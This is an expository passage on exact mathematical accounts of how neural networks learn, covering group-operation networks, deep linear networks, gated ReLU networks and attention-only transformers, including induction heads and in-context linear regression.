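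In a network trained on S₅, the traces of just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the 120 logits. Keeping only this part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. Different training runs produced networks that used different representations, so the group determined the possible modes but not which ones a network would use. Chughtai and colleagues also did not work out how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices.

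Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the networks use cosets instead. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group). In S₅, a typical coset is the set of 24 shuffles that send a particular card a to a particular position b. On this account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the product xy is in a particular coset. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of the answers outside that coset, and many neurons together rule out the wrong answers.

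Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons fit together. The missing structure is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For shuffles of four objects (S₄), one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron, which the matrices rotate and reflect. For shuffles of five objects (S₅), it is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

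Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and all neurons in a circuit share another vector, a. Adding up the neurons for all pairs gives the score of answer z:

−Σ b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · max(0, a·(b − b′))

For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, so the factor b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ is just b·b′. It is largest when b = b′, but the ReLU factor is then zero, so the largest terms subtract nothing from the score. This argument for why the right answer scores highest is only heuristic, but Wu and colleagues prove the result for certain representations. The formula also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first and ten for the second, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

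The score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so an ideal network of this kind has the same margin on all 14,400 input pairs, and checking one pair is enough. To get a guarantee for a trained network, Wu and colleagues build an ideal network from the trained network's weights and bound how far the two networks' scores can differ on each pair. The trained network must be right wherever the difference is smaller than the ideal network's margin. For N neurons and a group of size |G|, this method takes time proportional to N|G|², while trying every input takes time proportional to N|G|³.

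| Method, on 100 networks trained on S₅ | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not given |

The bound averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for roughly half. On inspection, another 45 networks deviated from the unified account. In some, the vector a varied between pairs, and in others some pairs were missing. For the 55 networks that did not deviate, the mean bound was 91.7%. So the explanation covers only about half the networks, even though the group is fully known, the networks are small and their accuracy is essentially 100%.

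The zeros for cosets are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wu and colleagues may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning the coset account into a bound. The experiments originally offered in support of the account, which measured the effect of altering parts of a network, are also weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network where the account could not be true.

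In a 2026 LessWrong post, Brook compared the dihedral and dicyclic groups of 104 elements. Their irreducible representations have the same dimensions and traces, but the groups have different subgroups. After training, information about cosets added nothing to what the representations in use already provided. That counts against a separate coset mechanism, but it does not show that the network multiplies matrices, because the test measures what information is present, not what the network uses. The unified account would predict the same result, since its neurons fit both descriptions, but the post does not discuss that account.

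The networks generalised in 129 of 138 runs for the dihedral group and 112 of 138 for the dicyclic group, where they also took about twice as long. Two groups with matching lists of modes can apparently differ in how easily networks learn them. However, this was Brook's first interpretability project, and it covers only one pair of groups. In a preliminary test with four runs per group, the difference in speed nearly disappeared when the network was four times as wide.

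### What happens when the symmetry is damaged

Real data is rarely a complete, error-free table. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on 80% of the addition table for p = 113, with random labels on 10% of the training examples. The result depended on weight decay, which shrinks weights in proportion to their size during training. Without it, the networks memorised the correct and random labels and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they reached almost 100% accuracy on the correctly labelled examples, the randomly labelled examples and the unseen pairs. With 0.0005, they still generalised but no longer memorised the random labels. With 0.001, training failed to converge.

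The mode equations explain why the cosine solution survives. Let r be the fraction of random labels, and let J be the matrix with 1 in every entry. For a fixed first number m, the average table of answers is now

(1 − r) · (shift by m) + r · J/p

J is shift-invariant and sends every mode except the constant one to zero. On average, random labels therefore only multiply the equations for the other frequencies by 1 − r, so 10% noise makes the drive towards each frequency 10% weaker. Any particular set of random labels or missing entries also adds an error with mean zero and variance that shrinks like 1/p³. The neurons that grew in the experiments were concentrated on one frequency, and almost all of their growth came from the correctly labelled examples.

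Missing entries visibly change the course of training. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the table for p = 23. At first, all the frequencies in each neuron grew and the network memorised its training examples, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell from about 5% to zero. Weight decay then removed all but the strongest frequency in each neuron, and the network began to generalise.

Very early in training, the random labels are easier to fit than the correct ones. Each answer appears exactly once in every row and column of the addition table, so correctly labelled examples that share an input never share an answer. A randomly labelled example can share both an input and a label with another example, and such partners reinforce each other. For a complete table with p = 113 and 10% noise, Wang and colleagues' formula gives an average of about two such partners for a randomly labelled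 example and 0.2 for a correctly labelled one.

The formula may not hold for every kind of error. Random errors preserve the symmetry on average, which is enough for the mode equations. But if someone changed every answer where m is larger than n, for example, the errors would not average out in the same way.

### Shared modes without a group

Wang and colleagues' derivation uses the group only to show that the tables of answers share a set of modes. This suggests the rival hypothesis that solvability requires the matrices in the learning equations to be simultaneously diagonalisable, and that a group is only one way to ensure this. For instance, the matrices with rows (5, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 2), (2, −1) share the eigenvectors (2, 1) and (1, −2). The corresponding eigenvalues are 6 and 1 for the first matrix and 3 and −2 for the second. Swapping the two coordinates changes both matrices, so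 the shared eigenvectors do not come from that symmetry.

Shared modes always come with a symmetry group, since flipping the sign of any mode leaves all the matrices unchanged. But these flips mix the original inputs rather than just relabeling them, and one can write them down only after finding the modes. So unlike the shifts of a clock, they don't help one find the modes.

The evidence so far does not separate the two hypotheses. Wang and colleagues tested their method on XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever the bits differ. For numbers from 0 to 63, the tables of answers share the Hadamard modes, which are lists of +1s and −1s, and trained neurons concentrated on these modes. But these numbers also form a group under XOR, because XOR amounts to adding each pair of bits modulo 2.

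The rival hypothesis is also too strict. The permutations in S₅ do not share a full set of one-dimensional modes, but Morwani and colleagues still find the maximum margin for S₅ in closed form. Splitting the problem into small enough blocks must therefore sometimes be enough. Shared modes also cannot be sufficient on their own, given the poor results with tanh.

Some real tasks have a group structure and others do not. Marchetti and colleagues point out that solving a Rubik's Cube and tracking a moving body both amount to multiplying group elements. Many other processes include irreversible steps. For example, a lamp might have one button that toggles it and another that turns it off. Pressing "off" erases the previous state, so the operations do not form a group. They also do not commute, because "toggle" then "off" leaves the lamp dark, while "off" then "toggle" leaves it lit. Their matrices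 therefore cannot share a full set of modes, which makes this a hard case under both hypotheses. Marchetti and colleagues propose such systems as a next step for their theory. Natural text is harder to classify, since its word statistics may have an approximate symmetry.

The decisive cases are tasks whose matrices share modes but which no useful relabelling of inputs and outputs leaves unchanged. If such tasks have closed-form solutions, then a closed form does not require a symmetry group. A closed-form solution for a task with neither shared modes nor small blocks would be evidence against both hypotheses.

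## Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no activation functions, so it can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has. But the extra layers make its learning dynamics nonlinear. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of the other layers, so every layer changes very slowly while all the weights are close to zero. As the weights in one layer grow, the other layers learn faster, so the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly.

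### One equation for each mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for the whole training path of such networks. With two layers and a squared-error loss, training depends on the data only through two matrices. C is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples and records how the inputs vary together. K is the average of yxᵀ and records how the targets y vary with the inputs. Under gradient flow,

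τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(K − W₂W₁C)

τ dW₂/dt = (K − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate and serves as the unit of time. The right-hand sides contain products of three weight matrices, which makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start. Saxe and colleagues therefore made two assumptions.

One is that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance, so C is the identity matrix. The other is that the initial weights are aligned with the task. The singular value decomposition splits K into modes, each of which connects an input direction to an output direction with a strength s. Under alignment, each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to those of the other modes. The first layer maps the mode's input direction to this hidden direction with weight a, and the second layer maps the hidden direction to the output direction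 with weight b.

The modes then never affect each other, and the matrix equations reduce to one pair of equations per mode:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

This is the network with two weights from earlier, with a target of s instead of 1, so a² − b² again stays constant. Let u = ab be the strength of the mode in the network so far. By the product rule,

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

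τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor u makes learning slow at the start, and the factor s − u makes it slow again near the end. It follows from this equation that ln(u/(s − u)) grows at the constant rate 2s/τ. Rearranging gives an S-shaped curve that starts at u₀ and levels off at s:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

The mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1), so stronger modes come first.

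For example, the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a mode of strength 3 for the sum of the two inputs and a mode of strength 1 for their difference. If both start at u = 0.001, the first reaches half strength at about 1.33τ and the second at about 3.45τ.

| Time | 0 | τ | 2τ | 3τ | 4τ | 5τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u for s = 3 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| u for s = 1 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

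At time 2τ, the product of the two layers has rows (1.50, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.50). The network has learned how the outputs depend on the sum of the inputs, but it still treats the two inputs almost identically.

In a single-layer network learning the same matrix, each mode follows τ dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, every mode reaches half strength after 0.69τ, however strong it is, so the order of learning comes from the second layer. Smaller initial weights in the two-layer network increase the time between modes. Dividing u₀ by 1,000 delays the strong mode by about 1.15τ and the weak one by 3.45τ, which moves the steps in the loss further apart.

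More layers make the start slower still. For D weight matrices with equal starting weights, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = D · u^(2 − 2/D) · (s − u)

At u = 0.001, a mode grows at about s/τ with one matrix, 0.002s/τ with two and 0.0003s/τ with three. Saxe and colleagues show that a larger initial u removes most of the delay caused by the extra matrices.

In the linear network, the modes usually have different strengths, so the data determine the order in which the network learns them. Clock addition has no such order, because the addition table contains every frequency equally and the random initial weights determine which one each neuron learns.

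Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 target features generated from a branching tree. The predicted curves roughly matched those of linear networks that started from small random weights, although these networks learned somewhat later than predicted because their modes competed at first. A network with tanh neurons behaved similarly. They warn that this similarity probably depends on the task, since tanh is almost linear for small inputs and the approximation should fail as the weights grow.

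### What takes the place of the group

This derivation needs no task symmetry, because every matrix has a singular value decomposition. Swapping the two inputs and also the two outputs leaves the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) unchanged, but the derivation doesn't use this symmetry. It also applies to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which no reordering of inputs and outputs preserves. The modes of that matrix have strengths of about 6.71 and 2.24, and by the same formula, they reach half strength at about 0.66τ and 1.72τ.

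Whitening provides some of the simplification that the group provided for clock addition. Suppose C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the target is the first input. Then K is the single row (2, 1), so the task's input direction is (2, 1). But C sends (2, 1) to (5, 4), which points in a different direction, so the equation for this mode also involves other directions. Whitening prevents this by making C the identity matrix, which leaves every direction unchanged.

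Full whitening is stronger than necessary. Saxe and colleagues show that the modes also separate if C only stretches the inputs along the task's own input directions, by different amounts. This means C and KᵀK are simultaneously diagonalisable, which is the rival condition from the previous section. The researchers found that this was approximately true for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Natural data can therefore have nearly shared modes even where nobody has identified a useful group.

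A group still has the advantage of giving formulas for the modes. The modes of a general matrix must be found numerically, because large matrices usually have no formula for their singular values in terms of their entries. The S-shaped curve is therefore a closed form only once the modes and their strengths are known.

Without whitening, even the end of training can lack a closed form. In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) studied linear networks with one output, weight decay and noise in the hidden neurons. They give a formula for all the lowest-loss weights that holds for arbitrary inputs but contains one unknown number. In general, that number is a root of a high-degree polynomial with no formula for its roots. It can be found for two-layer networks with whitened inputs. If both layers have weight decay γ and the noise is negligible, a mode of strength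 s ends at s − γ, or at zero if s is smaller than γ.

### From rich to lazy learning

Alignment is an awkward assumption, because someone would have to compute the task's modes before choosing the initial weights. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, replace it with a condition that does not mention the task:

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

The number λ measures how much larger the second layer's weights are than the first layer's. If the condition holds at the start, it holds throughout training.

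For a single aligned mode, λ is just b² − a². Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the earlier equation for u becomes

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) · (s − u)

With λ = 0, this is the equation of Saxe and colleagues. If |λ| is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and u approaches s exponentially. Every mode then reaches half strength after about 0.69τ/|λ|, so the modes are no longer learned one after another.

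These two extremes are examples of rich and lazy learning. In rich learning, the network's internal features change to suit the task, while in lazy learning they barely change and the network mostly learns to combine the features it already has. Dominé and colleagues found a mixture of the two in linear networks with very unequal layers. The layer with small weights learns the task's structure, while the layer with large weights hardly adapts.

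Their full solution does not require alignment. They combine W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₂ᵀ and W₂W₁ into one large matrix, which obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a quadratic differential equation with a known solution in terms of matrix exponentials. Kenji Fukumizu used this method in 1998 for λ = 0 and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and Lukas Braun and colleagues extended it to unequal numbers in 2022. The version by Dominé and colleagues allows any λ, but it still requires whitened inputs, and the hidden layer must have exactly as many neurons as the smaller of the input and output layers. The researchers think an exact description of the training path is generally impossible without whitened inputs.

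Dominé and colleagues also argue that ordinary random weights nearly satisfy the λ condition in wide networks. As all the layers widen in proportion, each entry of W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ approaches the corresponding entry of λI. But the number of entries also grows, so their small errors can add up to a large one. Saxe and colleagues point out that the squared singular values of a random Gaussian matrix stay spread out however large it is, so W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ as a whole may not be close to λI even when each entry is.

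The linear theory also applies approximately to some nonlinear networks when their initial weights are small. Suppose a neuron contributes v · φ(w · x), where φ is a smooth activation function with φ(0) = 0. While the weights are small, this is approximately φ′(0) · v(w · x), the contribution of a neuron in a two-layer linear network. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this approximation for perceptrons, attention layers and several other designs, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the weights. If the data matrices share their modes, the modes again switch on one after another in the approximate equations.

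The proof relies on a symmetry of the network rather than of the task. Swapping two neurons, together with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The proof does not cover the ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The approximation is useless for Gromov's quadratic clock network because the slope of z² at zero is zero, so the leading term vanishes.

### Symmetry in the data

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) apply the linear theory to how networks represent concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations. They use these directions to detect what a model is representing or to steer its behaviour. This works best if the direction is the same in every context.

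The paper's example has two concepts, shape and colour, each with two values. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives the shape direction among red objects. The same subtraction for blue objects gives a second shape direction. The alignment of shape is the cosine of the angle between these directions, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

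Let p be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let q be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Any function of these two values is a sum of four parts:

f(p, q) = f₀ + p·f₁ + q·f₂ + pq·f₃

The shape direction is then 2(f₁ + f₃) for red objects and 2(f₁ − f₃) for blue ones. Only the interaction f₃, the part of shape that depends on colour, makes them differ. If f₁ and f₃ are perpendicular and ν = |f₃|²/|f₁|², the alignment is

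(1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

Yang and colleagues do not whiten the inputs, so they separate the modes by explicitly assuming a symmetry. All inner products between examples must stay the same if we swap squares with circles throughout the data, swap red with blue, or reorder the examples within a class. This assumption applies to the inputs, the targets and the initial activations, and it implies that they all share five modes: the overall average, shape, colour, the interaction and the variation within classes. The first four are the Hadamard modes that appeared for XOR. The deep linear network does not itself require a symmetry group, but this analysis assumes one in the data.

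This assumption can easily fail in real data. If the red images were brighter than the blue ones, for example, swapping the colours would change the inner products.

The researchers also assume that the output layer is always at its best setting for the current hidden activations, with a penalty on large output weights. Let h be the strength of a mode in the hidden activations, and let X and Y be its strengths in the inputs and targets. Its training equation is

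dh/dt = 2γhXY/(1 + γh)²

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty. Late in training, γh is large, and the right-hand side is approximately 2XY/(γh). It follows that h² grows like 4XYt/γ, so h is proportional to √(XY). The ratio ν for the hidden activations therefore approaches √(νₓνᵧ), where νₓ and νᵧ are the ratios for the inputs and targets. This gives the law for the final alignment:

(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

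If νₓ = 1 and νᵧ = 0.04, for instance, the alignment is 0 in the inputs, 0.92 in the targets and 0.67 in the trained network. The network's alignment becomes perfect if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Ordinary labels that separately give shape and colour have no interaction.

The final alignment can be a poor guide to the alignment earlier in training. While γh is small, each mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to XY. If shape has the larger XY, it becomes large before the interaction does, and the alignment can rise well above its final value. With very small initial weights, the alignment comes close to 1 and stays there for a time proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the weights' initial scale. A practical training run could end before the alignment falls, so an observer might mistake this stage for the final result.

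Depth brings the hidden activations closer to the targets. With L hidden layers that grow in balance, the final ratio in the last layer is νₓ^(1/(L+1)) · νᵧ^(L/(L+1)). In the example above, six hidden layers raise the final alignment from 0.67 to 0.88.

The results for nonlinear networks are less complete. Yang and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide two-layer network with the same symmetry, a leaky ReLU or error-function activation never increases the size of the alignment and generally reduces it. They also find that the ReLU makes the final alignment depend more on the inputs. Under some further assumptions, targets without interaction guarantee perfect alignment in a ReLU network only if νₓ is at most 1, whereas they always guarantee it in a linear network.

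The researchers tested the theory on small convolutional networks trained on images of red and blue cubes and spheres. As predicted, the highest alignment during training was lower when the initial weights were larger, and the final alignment was higher in deeper networks. These tests confirm the direction of the effects but not the formulas.

They also tested the result about activation functions on two large pretrained models, by replacing the activation function in one MLP layer with the identity and measuring the alignment again. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the alignment of shape improved or stayed the same in all 24 layers. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, they changed only the last layer and measured alignment as the average cosine between the vectors that lead from a word to its translation. It rose for all 18 language pairs tested, each with 80 translated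 word pairs, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242.

Better alignment should also help a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, work on new words. The probe's average accuracy at telling the two languages in a pair apart rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and it fell for only one of the 18 language pairs, French and Spanish. But each test used only 80 words, so the average gain was less than one word per pair, and the drop for French and Spanish was one word. Alignment rose much more consistently, although the theory did not predict by how much. Gemma is also very different from the setting of the proof, which concerns a two-layer network and two binary concepts.

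### Gates and ReLU networks

Linear regression could produce everything a trained deep linear network computes, so there is arguably no algorithm inside the network to explain. The solutions above describe when the network learns each part of a matrix. People usually want an explanation more like the formula for clock addition, which describes how a network works out an answer.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) reply in *Make Haste Slowly* with gated deep linear networks, in which gates switch groups of neurons on or off depending on the input. Each pathway is linear while it is on, but the network as a whole can compute nonlinear functions. A pathway learns only from the examples for which it is on, so it has its own versions of C and K. If these matrices share their modes and the weights align with those modes, the training equations separate much as before.

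A ReLU neuron is a linear neuron with a gate that opens when its input is positive, so every ReLU network has an exact gated equivalent. Copying the gate of every neuron explains nothing, so this description is useful only if the neurons fall into a few groups that switch on and off together.

The simplest example is a version of XOR with four points. The first two coordinates are each 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they differ. The third coordinate is Δ for one label and −Δ for the other, so a linear rule can solve the task whenever Δ is positive. Jarvis and colleagues compared two arrangements of gates, one with a pathway for each label's two points and one with a separate pathway for each point.

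The arrangement with the stronger modes learns faster. The two points with the same label have opposite first and second coordinates, which cancel in K, so a shared pathway has strength Δ/2. A pathway for one point uses all three coordinates and has strength √(2 + Δ²)/4. These are equal when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. In simulations with 128 hidden neurons, the ReLU network closely followed the shared pathways above this value and the separate ones below it. It switched to a nonlinear solution when that became faster to learn, even though a linear one was still available.

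In a larger task, the input specifies an item and one of three contexts. The network must output some properties of the item in every context and others only in a particular context. Jarvis and colleagues matched a ReLU network on this task to four pathways. One is always on and learns the average pattern, while each of the other three is on in two of the three contexts. These three also produce outputs that are wrong for the current context, which the other pathways cancel. Linear regression on the inputs could not reveal this mechanism.

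Jarvis and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial reorderings, no other arrangement of gates has the same loss curve, but the last step of the proof relies on simulating the two remaining candidates. Symmetry also helps with the closed forms. When every context has the same hierarchy of properties, they solve the equations fully for three, four and five contexts. Without this shared hierarchy, they reduce training to a few equations per mode, which a computer has to solve.

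The match is no longer exact when the ReLU network has a second hidden layer. The weights align with the data at different times in different runs, and the loss curves vary. Over 100 runs, the most typical loss curve of the ReLU network was close to that of its gated counterpart, but the theory no longer predicted the path of an individual run.

This approach also requires someone to find the gates. Jarvis and colleagues proposed them from the structure of the problem in the XOR task, and for the task with contexts they show that a simple clustering method can recover them from a trained ReLU network. The equations can predict how fast a given arrangement of gates learns, but they do not identify the possible arrangements. If a task needs very many pathways, the gated network becomes as hard to interpret as the original neurons.

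## Attention-only transformers

An attention-only transformer is a transformer without MLP layers. Researchers have described such networks exactly in two ways. One is an algebraic identity that rewrites any given weights as a sum of simpler parts, whatever the task. The other starts from the training data and derives the weights that gradient flow reaches. The identity holds for ordinary softmax attention, but the most complete solutions of training are for linear attention, which uses the attention scores directly as attention weights.

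### One layer as a sum of paths

Let tⱼ be the one-hot vector of the token at position j and W_E the embedding matrix, so the residual stream there starts as W_E tⱼ. At position i, head h gives each position j up to and including i a share of attention Aᵢⱼ. It multiplies the vector at j by a value matrix and an output matrix, whose product is W_OV, and adds the results to the stream at i in proportion to the shares. The last matrix, W_U, turns the stream into logits. Apart from the calculation of the shares, every step is linear, so the product multiplies out into a sum:

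logits at i = (W_U W_E) tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ

where A and W_OV differ from head to head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use this identity to take small language models apart. The first term is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which. Each head then adds a term of its own.

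The shares come from a second product of matrices. If W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, the score between positions i and j is

tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) tⱼ

and a softmax over j turns the scores into shares. The bracketed matrix is the QK circuit, a table that gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. The OV circuit is W_U W_OV W_E, a table of how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Both tables stay the same whatever text the network reads.

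The identity requires no task symmetry and no assumption about the data. It also removes an arbitrary choice of basis from the weights, since rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, changes nearly every weight but neither circuit. In real transformers, biases fit into the identity easily, and position embeddings add terms to the QK circuit. Elhage and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by a factor that depends on the input.

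### A three-token example

Suppose a network with one head is given "keep it in" and must predict either "mind" or "bay". In its QK circuit, to use invented numbers, the current token "in" has a score of 2 with "keep" and 0 with "it" and with itself. Exponentiating these scores gives 7.39, 1 and 1, so "keep" receives 0.787 of the attention and the other two tokens receive 0.107 each. In the OV circuit, "keep" adds 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", since "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" both appear in the training data. The direct path adds 1 to "mind" because "in mind" is a common pair.

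| Path | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "in" | 1 | 0 |
| Head, from "keep" | 0.787 × 3 = 2.36 | 0.787 × 3 = 2.36 |
| Head, from "it" and "in" | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 3.36 | 2.36 |

The network gives "bay" 37% as much probability as "mind". The head cannot correct this, because the QK circuit does not depend on the next token and the OV circuit does not depend on the current one. If the head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues give this example and report that such errors are frequent in the one-layer models they trained.

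With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, far more than the matrices it comes from. The identity alone is therefore not a useful description of a language model by the compression standard used earlier. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a giant linear regression, which has no algorithmic mystery but too many weights for anyone to keep in mind. The one-layer transformers of Gross and colleagues, which pick the largest number in a list, are easier to study because their vocabularies are far smaller.

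One way to summarise an OV circuit is by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits, which is a form of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied. The measure is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

### Two layers and induction heads

In a two-layer network, the second layer's input includes the first layer's output. Multiplying out the layers gives the direct path, a term for each head, and a term for each pair of heads with one from each layer. In a pair term, the second-layer head moves information that the first-layer head has already moved. The first layer can also change the second layer's queries and keys, and therefore where the second layer attends.

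Changing the keys makes it possible to build an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains "Mr Dursley" and later another "Mr", the induction head predicts "Dursley". It needs two steps:

1. At "Dursley", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds a transformed copy of "Mr" to the stream.
2. At the later "Mr", the second-layer head compares its query with the keys. The key at "Dursley" now contains information about "Mr", so the two match. The head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit.

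In the algebra, this adds a new term to the second layer's attention score between positions i and j:

tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E) tⱼ₋₁

Here W_QK belongs to the second-layer head and W_OV to the first-layer head. If the matrix in brackets has large diagonal entries, the score is high whenever the token before position j matches the current token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

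Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless. The heads they had identified attended to the predicted positions. The researchers also found that the terms for pairs of heads reduced the loss in their two-layer model only slightly.

### What the identity leaves open

Recording the attention shares for one text and treating them as constants makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The shares differ between texts, so the identity gives no simple formula for the network's average output or accuracy, which would require adding up a softmax over every possible text.

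The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. With 12 heads per layer, the logits are a sum of 13 terms for one layer, 169 for two and about 2 × 10¹³ for twelve. Small terms can be dropped, but someone has to check that their sum is also small.

The expansion fails in transformers with MLP layers because an activation function acts on the sum of all the paths that reach a neuron, and σ(a + b) is generally not σ(a) + σ(b). MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in large models too, but expected this approach to explain only a small portion of such models.

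The identity also applies equally to trained and random weights, so it cannot explain why training produces an induction head.

### Linear attention learns one direction at a time

Theorists have made most progress on that question with in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples followed by a new input x_q. Each example pairs an input vector xₙ with a number yₙ = w · xₙ. The vector w is different in every prompt, and the network has to work out w · x_q from the examples without changing its weights. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) draw the D-dimensional inputs from a Gaussian with covariance Λ and w from a Gaussian with identity covariance.

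Some weights in this network can start at zero, and they then stay there. What remains of each head is a number v, a key vector k and a query vector q, and the network outputs

Σₕ v (k · β)(q · x_q), where β = (1/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ

This is a cubic function of the prompt, despite the name "linear attention", because β contains products of inputs and targets. On average β equals Λw, so the network has to learn to undo Λ.

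Many theoretical papers merge the key and query into a single matrix U, so that a head outputs v βᵀU x_q. This is linear in the products of the entries of β and x_q, and the network is therefore a two-layer linear network with those products as its inputs. The solution for deep linear networks carries over. For Λ = I and very small initial weights of size w₀, the network outputs σ(t) β · x_q, with

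σ(t) = e^(2√D t/τ) / ((1 + (D + 1)/N)(e^(2√D t/τ) − 1) + √D/w₀²)

This is an S-shaped curve, so the loss has one plateau and one sudden drop. With D = 4 and N = 31, σ levels off at 0.86. It stays below 1 because β is a noisy estimate, and shrinking a noisy estimate reduces the squared error.

Practical transformers keep the key and query separate, and training then looks different. While the weights are small, gradient flow increases the average product of each head's output with the correct answer, which is

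v kᵀΛ²q

For weights of a given overall size, this is largest when k and q both point along the eigenvector of Λ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the first principal direction, the one in which the inputs vary most. Once a head has learned this direction, the direction drops out of the expression for the other heads, and the next head to grow aligns with the second principal direction. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives this order by treating training as alternating between two phases. In the first, small heads turn toward whatever the network has not yet learned. In the second, the head that aligned first grows until the loss stops falling.

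After a head has aligned with a direction e of variance λ, only the size of its output remains to be learned. Its output is g (e · β)(e · x_q) for some number g. The best g is the average of (e · β)(e · x_q) times the correct answer, divided by the average of its square. Let T be the sum of all the eigenvalues of Λ. The two averages are λ² and λ²(λ + (λ + T)/N), so the head ends up computing

(e · Σₙ yₙxₙ)(e · x_q) / (T + (N + 1)λ)

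With many examples, this is approximately (e · w)(e · x_q), the part of the answer along e. After m heads have grown, the network performs principal component regression, which is regression using only the m directions in which the inputs vary most.

Zhang and colleagues also reduce the growth of each head to one equation. If v, k and q all have size v, then

τ dv/dt = λ²v²(1 − v³/g)

where g is the best value above. A head that starts at a small size v₀ takes a time of about τ/(λ²v₀) to grow, so a direction with half the variance takes four times as long. Their main example has four directions, N = 31 and an initial loss of 1. The formulas then give:

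| Variance λ | Average share of e · w recovered | Loss after learning this direction | Relative growth time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 88% | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 0.21 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 0.14 | 16 |

In six simulated runs, the loss plateaued close to the predicted levels. The predicted growth times are rougher estimates because they assume that each head starts at the same size and already points in its final direction.

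The functions and losses at the plateaus are exact for this model and data. The path between plateaus is only near-exact, because the growth equation assumes that one head changes at a time while the others stay fixed. This simplified equation has no general closed-form solution for v as a function of t, so Zhang and colleagues solved it numerically. Kunin and colleagues give a lower bound on the time of each drop. They prove that their two-phase approximation becomes exact for very small initial weights in a simpler kind of linear network, but there is no general proof yet.

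Real heads also have several key and query vectors, all sharing the same value weight. Once that weight has grown, the rest of the head learns quickly. In simulations with eight directions, training showed eight plateaus when each head had one key-query pair, four clear plateaus with two pairs, and two with four pairs.

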